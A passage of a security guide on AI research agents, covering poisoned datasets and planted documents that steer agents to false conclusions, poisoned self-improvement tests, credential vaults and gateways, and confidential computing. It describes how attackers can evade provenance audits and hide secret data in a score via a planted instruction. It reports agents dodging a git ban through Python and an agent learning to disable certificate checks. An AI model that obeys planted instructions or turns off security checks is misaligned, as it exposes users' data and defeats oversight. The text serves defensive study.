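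Client-side encryption of the dataset would considerably reduce what a breach of the host exposes. Hugging Face's workers could then no longer process the data for browsing or search, which is a small loss for 300 responses. An intruder at the host would still get the weights, the token and whatever the file names and descriptions reveal. The token would expose less if she limited it to the one repository where the Space saves its results.

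## False data in a pipeline that nobody has broken into

A dataset can pass a hash check and still be false if its owner uploaded false data. The researcher's agent may then reach a false result even though her laptop, the model host and the cloud services all work as intended.

Something similar has already happened without agents, and possibly without an attacker. In July 2026, the Australian university QUT (2026) reported that researchers had used two health datasets from Kaggle, a site where anyone can share data, in 125 peer-reviewed papers. Many of the papers built models to predict strokes or diabetes. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, the study behind the report, found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Three of the models showed signs of use in clinical practice, and journals have retracted seven of the papers. The study's lead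 author, Gibson, says in The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* that Kaggle told his team the datasets broke none of its policies.

Nobody has shown that someone invented these data to mislead people, but an attacker could upload false data in the same way.

### Misleading datasets in open repositories

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested this attack on research agents. The attacker downloads a genuine dataset, changes it to support a chosen conclusion, uploads the new version and waits for agents to find it. The attacker doesn't know the researcher's prompt and has no access to her agent. The data contain no hidden instructions, so this is not prompt injection. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques also lists false information and malicious instructions separately in its entry on *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*.

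The team falsified data on five topics:

| Topic | What the team falsified |
|---|---|
| Immigration and fertility in the EU and UK | Altered figures to create a strong link between the two |
| Hiring discrimination | Added invented studies from after 2021, where the genuine data end |
| Race and traffic stops in Philadelphia | Added invented stops from mid-2018 to 2024 |
| Safety of self-driving cars and human drivers in California | Invented mileage and fatal accidents, and changed severity labels |
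| Generative AI and motivation | Altered people's motivation scores |

Each dataset had a misleading description. For each topic, the team made two versions that pushed the agent towards opposite conclusions, and put only one online at a time.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received three prompts per topic, ranging from one neutral sentence to a detailed request for critical analysis. None mentioned a dataset. With five repeats, there were 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 450 runs.

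The agents downloaded the false dataset in 379 of the 450 runs (84.22%). The attack fully succeeded in 223 of the 450 (49.56%), meaning that false statistics or conclusions reached the write-up without any caveat or sign of suspicion. In another 44 runs, false results also reached the write-up, but the agent added a caveat or noticed something wrong.

The agents flagged the data in only 27 of the 450 runs (6.0%). They blamed honest error in 23 of those runs and recognised deliberate manipulation in four. For the researcher, whether the agent suspects error or manipulation matters less than whether it leaves the data out.

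Full success was most common with Gemini (62.0% of its 150 runs), followed by Claude (55.3%) and Codex (31.3%). The two opposite versions of the data worked about equally well. Some agents made the false data sound more trustworthy than its description did, for example by claiming the study was preregistered. Others criticised the genuine dataset, repeating objections the team had put in the description of the false one.

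Asking for critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61.33% with the shortest prompt to 26.67%, but it did not reliably improve detection. The drop came mostly from agents being less likely to download the false data, and more likely to discard it because it didn't suit the methods the prompt asked for.

To avoid spreading misinformation, the team kept the false datasets in private repositories and gave the agents a search tool that made the datasets look public. It also told the agents to use this tool first, so the 84% download rate may overstate how often agents would download such data in ordinary use. The results from the 379 runs in which agents downloaded the data are stronger evidence. The attack fully succeeded in 59% of those runs, and the agents flagged the data in 7%.

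All five topics are contested social questions. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that agents may have firmer expectations about what is true in medicine or the natural sciences, though many human researchers in medicine did not notice the problems with the Kaggle datasets.

### A scientist persona and a provenance audit

The team then tested two remedies that anyone can add as instructions, in a second set of 450 runs that all used the shortest prompt. A third of the runs had no extra instructions. Another third had a "scientist persona", which told the agent to be honest, rigorous and critical. The rest had the persona plus a provenance audit, a set of five checks on a dataset's origin and plausibility.

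| Instructions (150 runs each) | Agent used the false data | Full or partial success | Agent flagged the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Scientist persona | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Persona and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the persona, 36 of 150 runs (24.0%) reached a poisoned conclusion. The attack fully succeeded in 25 of the 150 (16.67%), a count that includes only runs in which the agent raised no caveat or suspicion. *Distributed Denial of Science* describes these 25 as the runs left with a poisoned conclusion, but its detailed results give the higher figure.

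With the audit, full success fell to 0 of 150. False results still got through in 13 runs, with a caveat or a partial warning. The audit also wrongly advised against genuine datasets in three cases, because they contained real statistical oddities.

The five checks work as follows:

- **Referencing papers:** the agent looks for a credible publication that cites or uses the dataset.
- **Social markers:** it looks at downloads, stars and other signs of popularity.
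- **Statistical anomalies:** it calculates simple figures such as the range, mean and median, and looks for impossible values or suspiciously even distributions.
- **Related datasets:** it finds other data on the same question and compares their scale, distributions and structure.
- **Caution about poisoning:** it considers whether someone may have altered the data to mislead.

Of the five checks, the comparison with related datasets best predicted whether an agent would rate a dataset as high risk, and the check for statistical anomalies came second. The agents gave these ratings after seeing the results of all five checks, so the ranking shows which checks influenced them most. Those checks may not be the most accurate.

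#### An attacker who knows the checks

Even against the same datasets, zero successes in 150 runs doesn't prove that the attack never works. An attack that works 2% of the time would still fail in all 150 runs about one time in 20.

The team did not test an attacker who knew about the audit, and the zero would probably not hold against one. The two Kaggle datasets would easily pass the check for referencing papers, because 125 peer-reviewed studies reference them. An attacker could also write a paper that references a false dataset. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she invented a disease, bixonimania, to show how AI systems pick up information. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates a paper on the disease to 15 March 2024. By 13 April, Microsoft's Copilot was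 describing bixonimania as a real and fairly rare condition.

Popularity is even easier to fake. Gyevnár and colleagues note that on three of the four platforms they used, download counts include owners' downloads of their own datasets.

An attacker can run the statistical checks before uploading and fix any problems they find. Data invented from scratch may still look wrong on closer inspection. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, three AI models generated data to match summary figures about hip fracture patients. The results reproduced many of the averages but not the relationships between variables. An attacker who alters one column of a genuine dataset avoids much of this problem.

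The comparison with related datasets is harder to beat. If good independent data exist, false data must stay close to them to pass, which limits how much they can mislead. But the attacker could choose years that no other dataset covers, or upload several false datasets that agree with each other. An attacker can't fake the caution about poisoning, but it gives the agent no new evidence.

Experience with prompt injection also suggests caution. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that adapting attacks to some defences raised their success rate from near zero to over 90%, though a different kind of defence held up in the paper's own test.

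### Planted documents that support each other

False documents can also influence which questions an agent asks. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that split a question into smaller ones, search the web for each and combine the answers into a long report. For each question, the team wrote five false documents that built up an argument, with later documents citing the conclusions of earlier ones. In one example, the documents led an agent asked about commercial nuclear fusion to investigate "sonofusion", which they presented as the dominant technology.

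The team scored each report by the share of its claims that matched the planted documents, giving more weight to claims that shape a reader's overall view. A plain factual claim had a weight of 4, and a claim that framed the whole topic had a weight of 8. A report with 20 factual and 10 framing claims, five of each matching the planted documents, would score (5 × 4 + 5 × 8)/(20 × 4 + 10 × 8) = 37.5%.

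The average score across 25 questions was 26.4%. The score is a weighted share of the reports' claims, so it can't be compared with the 49.56% of runs in which false datasets succeeded. The team simulated the competition between planted and genuine web pages and considers its scores an upper bound for the live web.

Another experiment separated the planted documents' effect on the agent's plan from their effect on its later searches. When the plan came from a run with one planted document, the score stayed at 14.1% as the number available to later searches rose from one to five. When the plan came from a run with five, the score was 22.8% even with only one available to later searches. Much of the harm therefore came from the documents changing what the agent looked for.

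Pan and colleagues' defence repeats the original question whenever the agent plans new searches. On a subset of 10 questions, this cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. The planted documents can still appear in the search results, and an attacker could word them to match the original question closely.

A single comment on a public page may be enough to put false data in an AI agent's report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied short edits to public pages such as discussion threads. When agents retrieved an edited page, 38% to 51% of their reports included the fake product or other entity that the edit promoted, according to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*.

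### Poisoned tests for agents that rewrite themselves

A misleading test can affect an agent for longer than a misleading document if the agent uses the test to improve itself. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied three experimental coding agents that take a set of programming tests, then change their own tools or instructions based on where they failed.

In the poisoned tests, the agent had to fetch web pages from servers whose certificates no recognised authority had signed. A program normally refuses such a connection because it can't confirm the server's identity. The agent could pass only by switching off the certificate check, which can be reasonable on a private test server but is dangerous elsewhere.

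An agent called Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the lesson to ordinary work too. After five rounds of self-improvement, it solved ten new tasks three times each, using public sites with valid certificates, and switched off the certificate check in all 30 solutions. When it trained on a clean version of the tests instead, it did so in none of the 30. A second pair of runs gave the same result.

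The attack did not work on one of the three agents until Roesner and Kohno modified its instructions, which had discouraged changes aimed at a particular test. Other kinds of flaw spread less reliably.

The flaw was hard to remove. Further training of Hyperagents on clean tests, or on a general security benchmark with an added certificate task, left all 30 solutions vulnerable. Tests that penalised this particular flaw reduced the number of vulnerable solutions to zero, but designing them required knowing what the poison was. In another of the agents, an added language-model security reviewer approved the harmful change in one round and rejected it in the next.

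The researcher's own agent doesn't rewrite itself this way, but if she used one that did, its code might connect to her database without checking the certificate. A stranger on a café's wireless network could then impersonate the database and collect her password.

### Authentic data and true data

Encryption and authentication don't prevent these attacks, because they show where data came from and that nobody altered it in transit, not whether it is true. A false dataset passes both checks if the attacker uploaded and signed it. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft standard for signed digital credentials, states that being verifiable "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

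The exposed-set procedure misses this threat too. The attacker has compromised no component and holds no credentials, so the exposed set is empty, but the researcher's results are still wrong. If she uses someone's data without checking it, that person is part of her trusted computing base for those results.

Signatures help against altered copies if the genuine publisher signs its data and her agent accepts no other signature. But a dataset presented as a new, extended version from a different team would not need the original signature. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could certify datasets as real. Such a certificate would be only as reliable as the certifier's investigation of the data's origins.

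### Independent sources and choices made in advance

False data has long been a problem in ordinary science. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an audit by editors of the journal *Anaesthesia*, who examined individual participants' records from 153 clinical trials and found false data in 44% of the trials. Scientists' usual precautions still help when an agent does the work, but they slow it down.

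Suppose the researcher adds a few well-known puzzles to her study, and 60% of her 300 participants give the tempting wrong answer. Her agent finds a dataset of 2,000 invented people, only 30% of whom give that answer. If the agent combines the two datasets, it will report an error rate of about 34%. If it reports them separately, the gap will give her a reason to investigate.

The sources must be independent for this to work. Two datasets copied from the same file count as one source, as do five documents that cite each other. Tracing their origins takes time, and a new question may have only one source. Running the five-check audit on ten candidate datasets adds 50 checks to each study. Using three different agents triples that number, but in Gyevnár and colleagues' tests, counting a warning from any one of them raised the audit's detection rate by about 19 percentage points.

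The researcher can also preregister her data choices by publicly recording which datasets she will use, and her rules for excluding data, before she sees any results. This stops the agent from adding a convenient dataset it finds halfway through. It doesn't help if she chose a false dataset to begin with, so she has to check the datasets before she registers the plan.

Preregistration also works only if someone compares the plan with the finished paper. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a project that did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that the authors had added without saying so. This is easier in an automated pipeline, because a short script can compare the hash of every dataset the pipeline loads with a list in the plan. But the agent can then no longer choose its own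 data, which is part of what makes it useful. If it finds a better dataset later, it has to stop until the researcher approves and reports the change.

If a dataset matters to the conclusion, she should also write to the people who collected it and ask how they did so. An attacker could answer with lies, but would then have to invent a study that holds up under her questions. Waiting for a reply may take longer than the research itself, since a dataset's owner can easily take a week to answer an email and Wehr and colleagues' agents finished a whole project in about 17 hours.

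## Moving the agent and the keys apart: containers, vaults and gateways

Many of the losses in the earlier sections, such as those from the LiteLLM malware and the pasted database password, were larger because the agent, or a program running beside it, could read a key. Several designs from 2026 therefore let the agent make authenticated calls without holding the key. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, calls this credential brokering and believes the industry is converging on it.

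Separating an agent from its keys is difficult because the agent needs a key even to call its own model. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that a design has to hide the key from the program that uses it.

Suppose the researcher no longer wants the notebook to hold a database key. Colab returns 300 scores, and the laptop checks their format as before. The agent then adds them to the score table with one web request to Supabase. Without special protection, the agent would read the secret key from the settings file and put it in the request, and the same key would also let the agent empty the table.

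### Terok: a container on the laptop

Terok is an open-source tool that runs a coding agent on the researcher's own machine in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. Vyskočil and colleagues want the agent to work for long stretches without supervision. They argue that people who have to confirm every command end up allowing everything. Lists of forbidden commands fail too, because agents have reportedly got round a ban on git by calling it from Python.

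The design separates five scopes: the laptop, the container, the site that hosts the shared code, the model provider and the rest of the internet, which includes the database. The write would go like this:

1. Terok starts a container with a fresh copy of the code repository. The settings file stays outside, provided that the researcher never committed it to the repository.
2. The container receives a phantom token, a short-lived stand-in for the real key.
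3. The agent sends the scores with the phantom token to a broker, a program that runs on the laptop outside the container.
4. The broker replaces the phantom token with the real key and forwards the request to Supabase.

terok's *Security*, part of the project's documentation, describes this exchange for API keys and login tokens. The services listed in terok's *Single-agent task runner for hardened Podman containers* include model providers, GitHub and GitLab, so she would probably have to set up the route to Supabase herself. She would also need Linux, which terok requires.

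Vyskočil and colleagues trust the laptop, its operating system's kernel, the container isolation software and the safeguards outside the container. They don't trust the model, any instructions injected into it, or the code it writes. They leave container escapes, a compromised laptop and an untrustworthy model provider out of scope. The paper reports no experiment, so the case for Terok rests on its design.

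The provider can still read the prompts and send harmful commands. But those commands, and any that a router has altered, would run in the container, where they couldn't reach the browser's cookies. If the agent had installed the malicious LiteLLM release in the container, the malware would have found phantom tokens instead of keys. Terok's firewall, which lets the container reach only approved addresses, would also have blocked the domain where the malware sent stolen data.

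That protection is incomplete because the approved addresses include package indexes and code-hosting sites. Malware carrying its own GitHub token could post the researcher's files to a repository, much as the Nx malware did using its victims' accounts. According to terok's *token broker*, the broker also doesn't yet check which container a phantom token came from, so a token copied from one task might work in another.

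Terok adds a review step for code by holding the agent's changes in a local copy of the repository until the researcher passes them on. terok's *Concepts* warns that this gate is "not a hard barrier" without the firewall, because the agent could add another destination. Database writes don't wait for review, so the 300 scores would reach Supabase as soon as the agent sent them.

### Corvic's vault: adding the key on the way out

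*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vault that adds the key only when a request leaves the program. All the authors work for Corvic AI, and the vault they tested is the company's own product.

The vault stores a connector for each outside service, which records the service's address, the key, and the header (a labelled field in a web request) that should carry the key. To write the scores, the agent produces code that names the Supabase connector, and the code runs in Corvic's sandbox without the key. After the request leaves the program, the vault adds the key if the destination matches the connector's address. If a malicious instruction sends the request to another server, that server would receive the scores but not the key.

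The team ran two experiments in September 2026, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. All 16 security checks gave the result the team had specified in advance. The team found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or at 12 common file locations. Three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, returned no key either. The GitHub call succeeded although the program never held a key. This success is important evidence because a sandbox without internet access would also have passed every check for leaks.

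The FRED call failed because the vault put the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the researcher's write to Supabase would fail the same way if the connector put her key in the wrong place. A direct Postgres connection has no web headers, so she would have to use Supabase's web interface.

Sixteen checks show that the key stayed hidden from ordinary code looking in the usual places. The team did not test redirects (replies that send a program to another address) or a destination that an attacker had taken over. It also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored keys, separates its customers or restricts its administrators.

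A customer has to trust those untested parts, because the vault's operator becomes one more company that holds her keys. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Hugging Face, which reported in June 2024 that someone had gained access to secrets users had stored for their Spaces.

### aiAuthZ: a gateway on another machine

Terok keeps the real key on the laptop, and Corvic keeps it on its own platform. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves both the key and the decision about whether to use it to a gateway, a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. The agent can ask the gateway to make a call, but it can't read or change the gateway's rules.

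1. The researcher sends the message "store today's scores" with a signature. The signature covers her identity, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a number that works only once, so nobody can replay the message later.
2. The gateway checks the signature and ties the session to her.
3. The agent asks the gateway to insert the scores. It has to quote the identifier of her latest message, and it refers to the database key by name.
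4. The gateway checks whether her role may use this tool, whether the details of the call are allowed, and whether she has reached the limit on calls. It records its decision in a hash chain.
5. If the call passes, the gateway adds the key and forwards the request to Supabase.

The last step is optional. By default, the gateway only approves or rejects each call. The agent's own software makes the approved calls and would need the key to do so.

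Kodathala treats the gateway machine, its master encryption key and the users' signing keys as trusted, and the agent, everything it reads and every call it proposes as untrusted. A compromised gateway defeats the design. The design also does not cover harmful actions that the owner is allowed to take, or series of permitted calls that do harm together.

An agent that keeps its own tools can bypass the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on, the model used those tools and never used the gateway. To prevent this, a researcher would have to remove the built-in tools or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway.

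#### Tests by the system's own author

Kodathala built and evaluated aiAuthZ alone and has published the code. The main test put 15 language models through eight attack scenarios. One model refused every attack, and the others that completed the test refused between 38% and 75%. The most expensive model refused half. No attack reached a tool when the aiAuthZ gateway was in place.

The zero follows almost directly from the test's design, as Kodathala acknowledges. The test treated the caller as someone other than the owner, and the policy denied such callers the tools that the attacks needed. The result still shows that the outcome no longer depended on the model.

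This result doesn't apply to the researcher, because she is the owner. If a participant hides an instruction in the survey's free-text box, the agent reads it in her session and acts on it with her rights. Her signature proves that she sent the latest message, but not that the agent is doing what she asked. Only the limits on the call itself can stop the agent from carrying out the hidden instruction.

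A test on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, comes closer to her case, because the injected instruction and the user shared one identity. Without any defence, the attack achieved its goal in none of 20 trials with either of two models, so the gateway had little to prevent. Its rules, such as a list of approved payees, did block seven calls that would have served the attacker. They also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

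Checking identity matters more when several people share an agent. The full design blocked all nine attack cases, whereas a version that checked the details of a call but not who was asking blocked four. Kodathala wrote the second version to imitate a rival design, so the comparison shows what the identity check adds but doesn't measure the rival product.

### What an agent can do with a key it can't read

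In the notation of the first section, a vault removes the credential k from the agent's exposed set but may leave everything that k opens, O(k), inside it. The agent can still request all 300 responses, or the deletion of every score, if the broker forwards such requests. But as with a hardware-held key, an attacker can't steal the key itself, so the access ends when the researcher stops the container or ends the session.

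Kenney and colleagues' risk ratings reflect this. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5, before and after adding the vault. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connector with too many rights. These scores are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, but the order seems right.

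They therefore recommend checking each call outside the model and limiting what every key may do. For the researcher's write, a policy could look like this, in simplified form rather than any product's syntax:

```yaml
call: insert_scores
destination: the researcher's Supabase project
operation: add rows to "scores"
amount: 300 rows per call, each score from 0 to 1
rate: 2 calls per day
anything else: refuse
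```

The destination rule stops the agent from sending scores to a stranger's server, and the operation rule stops it from deleting old scores. The amount and rate rules together limit the damage. If she checks the table every D days, the agent can add at most 300 × 2 × D rows between checks, which is 4,200 in a week. aiAuthZ's rules cover file paths, web addresses, recipients, the size of a write and the number of calls, so the limits on rows and values would have to go into the tool that makes the call or into the database.

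Like a spending cap, a rate limit does little for secrecy, because a single permitted reading of the response table would disclose everyone's answers.

#### Harm within the rules

Suppose the scoring script wrongly gives forty participants a score of 0. The agent inserts 300 rows in the first call of the day, and every score is between 0 and 1, so the policy allows the write. The published result will be wrong.

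A permitted write can also leak data. Suppose that another rule lets the agent read the solutions, that participants can look up their own scores, and that each puzzle has four possible answers. A participant plants an instruction telling the agent to hide the solutions in that participant's score. A score with 15 decimal places, such as 0.318204775190263, can take about 10¹⁵ values, enough to encode the solutions to 24 puzzles (4²⁴ is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴). The participant then looks up the score and decodes it. Rounding every score to two decimal places would limit the leak to three solutions per score.

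Reading the solutions and writing a score are both legitimate, so a gateway that judges one call at a time will miss this. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime with a second check for such cases. It labels data by sensitivity, tracks the labels as the agent works, and refuses to deliver data to a recipient who isn't cleared for it. A person can approve a single exception, and each permission to act can expire after a set number of uses. Zhang's own tests found no safety failure in 33 tasks.

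The researcher could label the solutions secret and the score table open to participants. But even a legitimate score comes from a process that has read the solutions, so it would probably be labeled secret too. She would then have to approve every batch of scores herself, and she could easily miss a message hidden in the fifteenth decimal place.

### What the designs leave out

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) makes similar assumptions to Terok but controls the agent's calls differently. The model proposes a call, and a runtime on the same machine allows it, refuses it or asks the user. In read-only mode, the agent couldn't write the scores at all. In the mode for ordinary project work, the runtime asks before broad network actions, so the researcher would probably have to confirm the write.

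| Design | Has to be trusted | Excluded or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Terok | Laptop, kernel, container software, broker and firewall | Compromised laptop, container escape, dishonest model provider |
| Corvic's vault | Vault, sandbox and their operator | Redirects, compromised destinations, storage of the keys |
| aiAuthZ | Gateway machine and signing keys | Compromised gateway, tools that bypass it, harm by permitted calls |
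| Agentao | Host program, runtime and operating system | Compromised machine, kernel or user account |
| Agent libOS | Runtime, storage, operating system, approving person, service providers | Recipients who pass data on, effects outside the runtime |

The *threat model* of a tool that keeps credentials away from Claude excludes the contents of the project folder, because Claude has to read the folder to be useful. A researcher who wants to keep her idea from the model host therefore has to keep it out of the folder, however the keys are stored.

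Excluding a compromised host from the threat model is not in itself a defect, because some component has to hold the key and decide when to use it, and that component can't protect anything once an attacker controls it. This makes it part of the trusted computing base under the 1992 definition. A design can shrink or move this base, but no design can survive the compromise of every component.

A good base runs few programs and is hard for outsiders to reach. The researcher's laptop is a poor choice on both counts, because she also uses it to read email, browse the web and try out new packages. terok's *Security & Design* assumes that an attacker can run any code inside the container but has no access to the host. That assumption holds if the agent installs a malicious package in its container, but not if the researcher installs the same package herself in another window, because the malware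 then runs under her account, next to the broker and the vault.

Terok therefore excludes one of the most likely ways for a laptop to be compromised, and she shouldn't count on it for protection against that. But its design makes such a compromise less likely, because agents install a lot of software and in Terok they no longer install it directly on the laptop.

aiAuthZ has a better base, because a gateway needs no browser, email or experimental packages. The loss is larger if somebody does break in, since the attacker gets every stored key together with the rules and the log. The April attacks on LiteLLM proxies show how quickly attackers go after such a collection of keys.

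### A second machine for one researcher

Suppose the gateway runs on a small server and malware controls the laptop. The malware finds no database key to copy, but it can still send commands to the gateway, because the researcher's signing key is probably on the laptop and anyone who has that key can sign messages as her. Under the example policy, the attacker could add up to 600 false scores a day but couldn't delete the genuine ones, raise the limits or erase the gateway's log. To cut off this access, she would use another device to revoke that one signing key. She would have to replace any other keys she had left on the laptop, as before.

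This depends on how she administers the gateway. If the laptop holds a saved login for it, the first round of the exposed-set procedure adds the gateway and the second adds everything the gateway's keys open. The laptop is then back in the trusted computing base, and she has gained almost nothing. To avoid this, she would have to administer the gateway from another device or with a hardware key that requires a touch.

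The gateway adds negligible delay. Its decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds in Kodathala's tests. That excludes the trip to another machine, but a rival system that consults a cloud service has a reported typical delay of 53 milliseconds, and the model calls took between one and 12 seconds. The main drawback is the time she has to spend installing updates, keeping backups, and adjusting the policy whenever it blocks something legitimate, as it did with the first-time payment. If the server fails the night before a deadline, her pipeline stops. On a rented server, the operator could also read the keys in memory unless special hardware hides them.

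She can get most of the benefit for this one write without a gateway, because her database already runs on another machine. She can narrow the restricted database role described earlier so that it can only add scores, and have Postgres reject any score outside the range 0 to 1 and any second score for the same participant in the same run.

A gateway is worth the trouble when a researcher depends on keys whose permissions the service can't restrict enough, such as a hosting token that can also delete a storage volume. It also makes sense for a lab that shares one agent among several people and already has somebody to maintain a server.

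## Hiding data from the host: confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to stop the operator of a rented gateway or notebook from reading the keys and data in its memory. A trusted execution environment is an area of a machine that the processor protects from the machine's operator. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software is running in that area. Cloud companies mostly sell this as a confidential virtual machine, a rented computer whose memory the host's administrators can see only in encrypted form.

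Confidential computing would be useful to the researcher because a machine must have the key to her encrypted responses to score them. She would rather give that key to a scoring program that no host can inspect than to Colab.

### From encrypted memory to a released key

Suppose she rents a confidential virtual machine and sends it her scoring program. The details differ between chip makers, but the exchange goes roughly like this:

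1. The processor creates a memory key that never leaves the chip. It encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor, the host's program for dividing one physical machine among customers, sees only the encrypted version.
2. As the virtual machine starts, each component gets hashed before it runs. If cᵢ is the i-th component and m₀ a fixed starting value, the measurement is mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)). As in her chain of results, changing one component changes every later value.
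3. The researcher's laptop sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key.
5. The laptop checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the nonce and the public key match, and that the measurement is the expected one.
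6. Only then does the laptop send the data key, encrypted so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

The nonce stops the operator from replaying a report it saved before altering the software. The hash of the public key prevents the operator from showing the researcher a genuine report from a protected machine while connecting her to another machine that the operator can read.

The encrypted connection must also end inside the protected machine, because a protected model server doesn't help if an ordinary server in front of it decrypts the prompts. In the Dragos experiment, the host had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model ran. According to The Hacker News, this indicates that the thief copied traffic where it first arrived.

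### What the client has to know beforehand

The check in step 5 means little unless the researcher knows which measurement to expect. If she copies the value from the operator's website, the check can pass even if the program secretly saves every response. She needs the source code, and she has to read it or trust someone who has. She also needs a build process that produces identical output on any computer, so she can calculate the measurement herself.

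Reproducible firmware builds aren't always available. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a request for a reproducible build of Google Cloud's firmware failed because Google builds its version with proprietary tools.

She also has to know what the measurement leaves out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system that loaded some of its settings after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used one of those settings to load malicious code at start-up without changing the measurement. The audit found 28 issues, eight of which might have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. The researcher's scoring program would have the same weakness if it read its settings from a file that the operator could edit.

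### Omega: an agent and its model in one protected machine

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, extend this protection from one program to a group of agents and the model they use. Their system, Omega, assumes an attacker who controls all of the cloud's software, including the hypervisor, network and storage. The trusted computing base consists of AMD's processor protection (SEV-SNP), an Nvidia H100 graphics processor in confidential mode, and Omega's own runtime. Omega treats agents, models and prompts as untrusted until it has measured them.

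A standard confidential virtual machine protects only the CPU's memory, which would leave prompts and model weights readable on the GPU. Omega therefore checks a separate attestation from the GPU and encrypts everything that passes between the two chips.

Inside the virtual machine, the AMD hardware enforces three levels of privilege:

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Records measurements at start-up and assigns memory permissions |
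| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Controls storage, network and graphics processor, and checks agents' actions |
| 2 | Agents and model service | Do the work, without direct access to network or disk |

An agent that follows a malicious instruction can't read the memory of the levels above it or of other agents. To use a tool, it has to send each call through the orchestrator, which checks the call against a policy and logs the decision. The orchestrator works much like the aiAuthZ gateway, except that the host can't read the orchestrator's memory. For the researcher, the policy might allow one function that fetches responses and another that adds scores.

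Omega saves time by measuring the platform only once. After each task, it measures the input, the policy and the result, and combines these with stored measurements of the model and the agent's code. The researcher would receive her scores with a signed statement of which model and code produced them.

An incident at the model host Prime Intellect shows why she might want this. According to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), an intruder replaced the model behind one endpoint with a copy altered to refuse less. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, refusals fell from 98 of 100 prompts to 1, while scores on two capability tests did not change. The swap would have badly distorted the results of a study of refusals, but a researcher studying reasoning would probably not have noticed it. A signed model response wouldn't necessarily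 have helped, because the host didn't know about the swap, but a measurement of the loaded weights would have changed.

#### Tests and overhead

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with MCP-SecBench, a set of attacks on the connections between agents and tools. They report that Omega prevented a range of real-world attacks while the agents remained usable. They also report that Omega performs as well as deployments without confidential hardware, and that messages between agents arrive more than ten times faster than if each agent ran in its own confidential virtual machine.

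Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine because starting a separate one for each agent would be slow. In tests, a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, so a study that launched 100 short-lived agents one after another would spend about 30 minutes waiting. Storage was also slower than on an ordinary virtual machine. Random reads fell from 380,000 to 273,000 per second (28% less), and writes fell from 247,000 to 207,000 (16% less). Omega uses a more direct route to the disk to reduce this loss. With one agent and 300 responses, the researcher would hardly notice these delays.

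Omega assumes that a component that has passed its check will keep behaving as measured, so it doesn't defend against a later compromise. Its threat model also excludes denial of service, physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Outside services remain untrusted, and the database company can still read whatever the agent sends it. Because the model has to run inside the machine, the researcher can use only models whose weights she can get.

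### AgenTEE: protecting companies' secrets on a user's device

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent program, the model and third-party applications into separate confidential virtual machines on the user's own device. Each virtual machine proves what it is running to the company that supplies its component, and the company then sends it the model weights or private code.

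The main purpose of this is to protect other people's secrets from the device, rather than to protect the researcher's laptop. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the user trusts her own device, while the companies trust neither the device's operating system nor each other. If malware took over the operating system, it couldn't read a key held in one of the protected machines. But the researcher would still type her requests in an ordinary window, where the malware could read them and add its own. A hardware-held key would leave her in much the same position.

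AgenTEE ran less than 5.15% slower than the same components running as ordinary processes. Abdollahi and colleagues measured this on a prototype using a small, inexpensive board, because nobody yet sold devices with the Arm technology AgenTEE needs. They caution that the prototype can't exactly predict the speed of future hardware.

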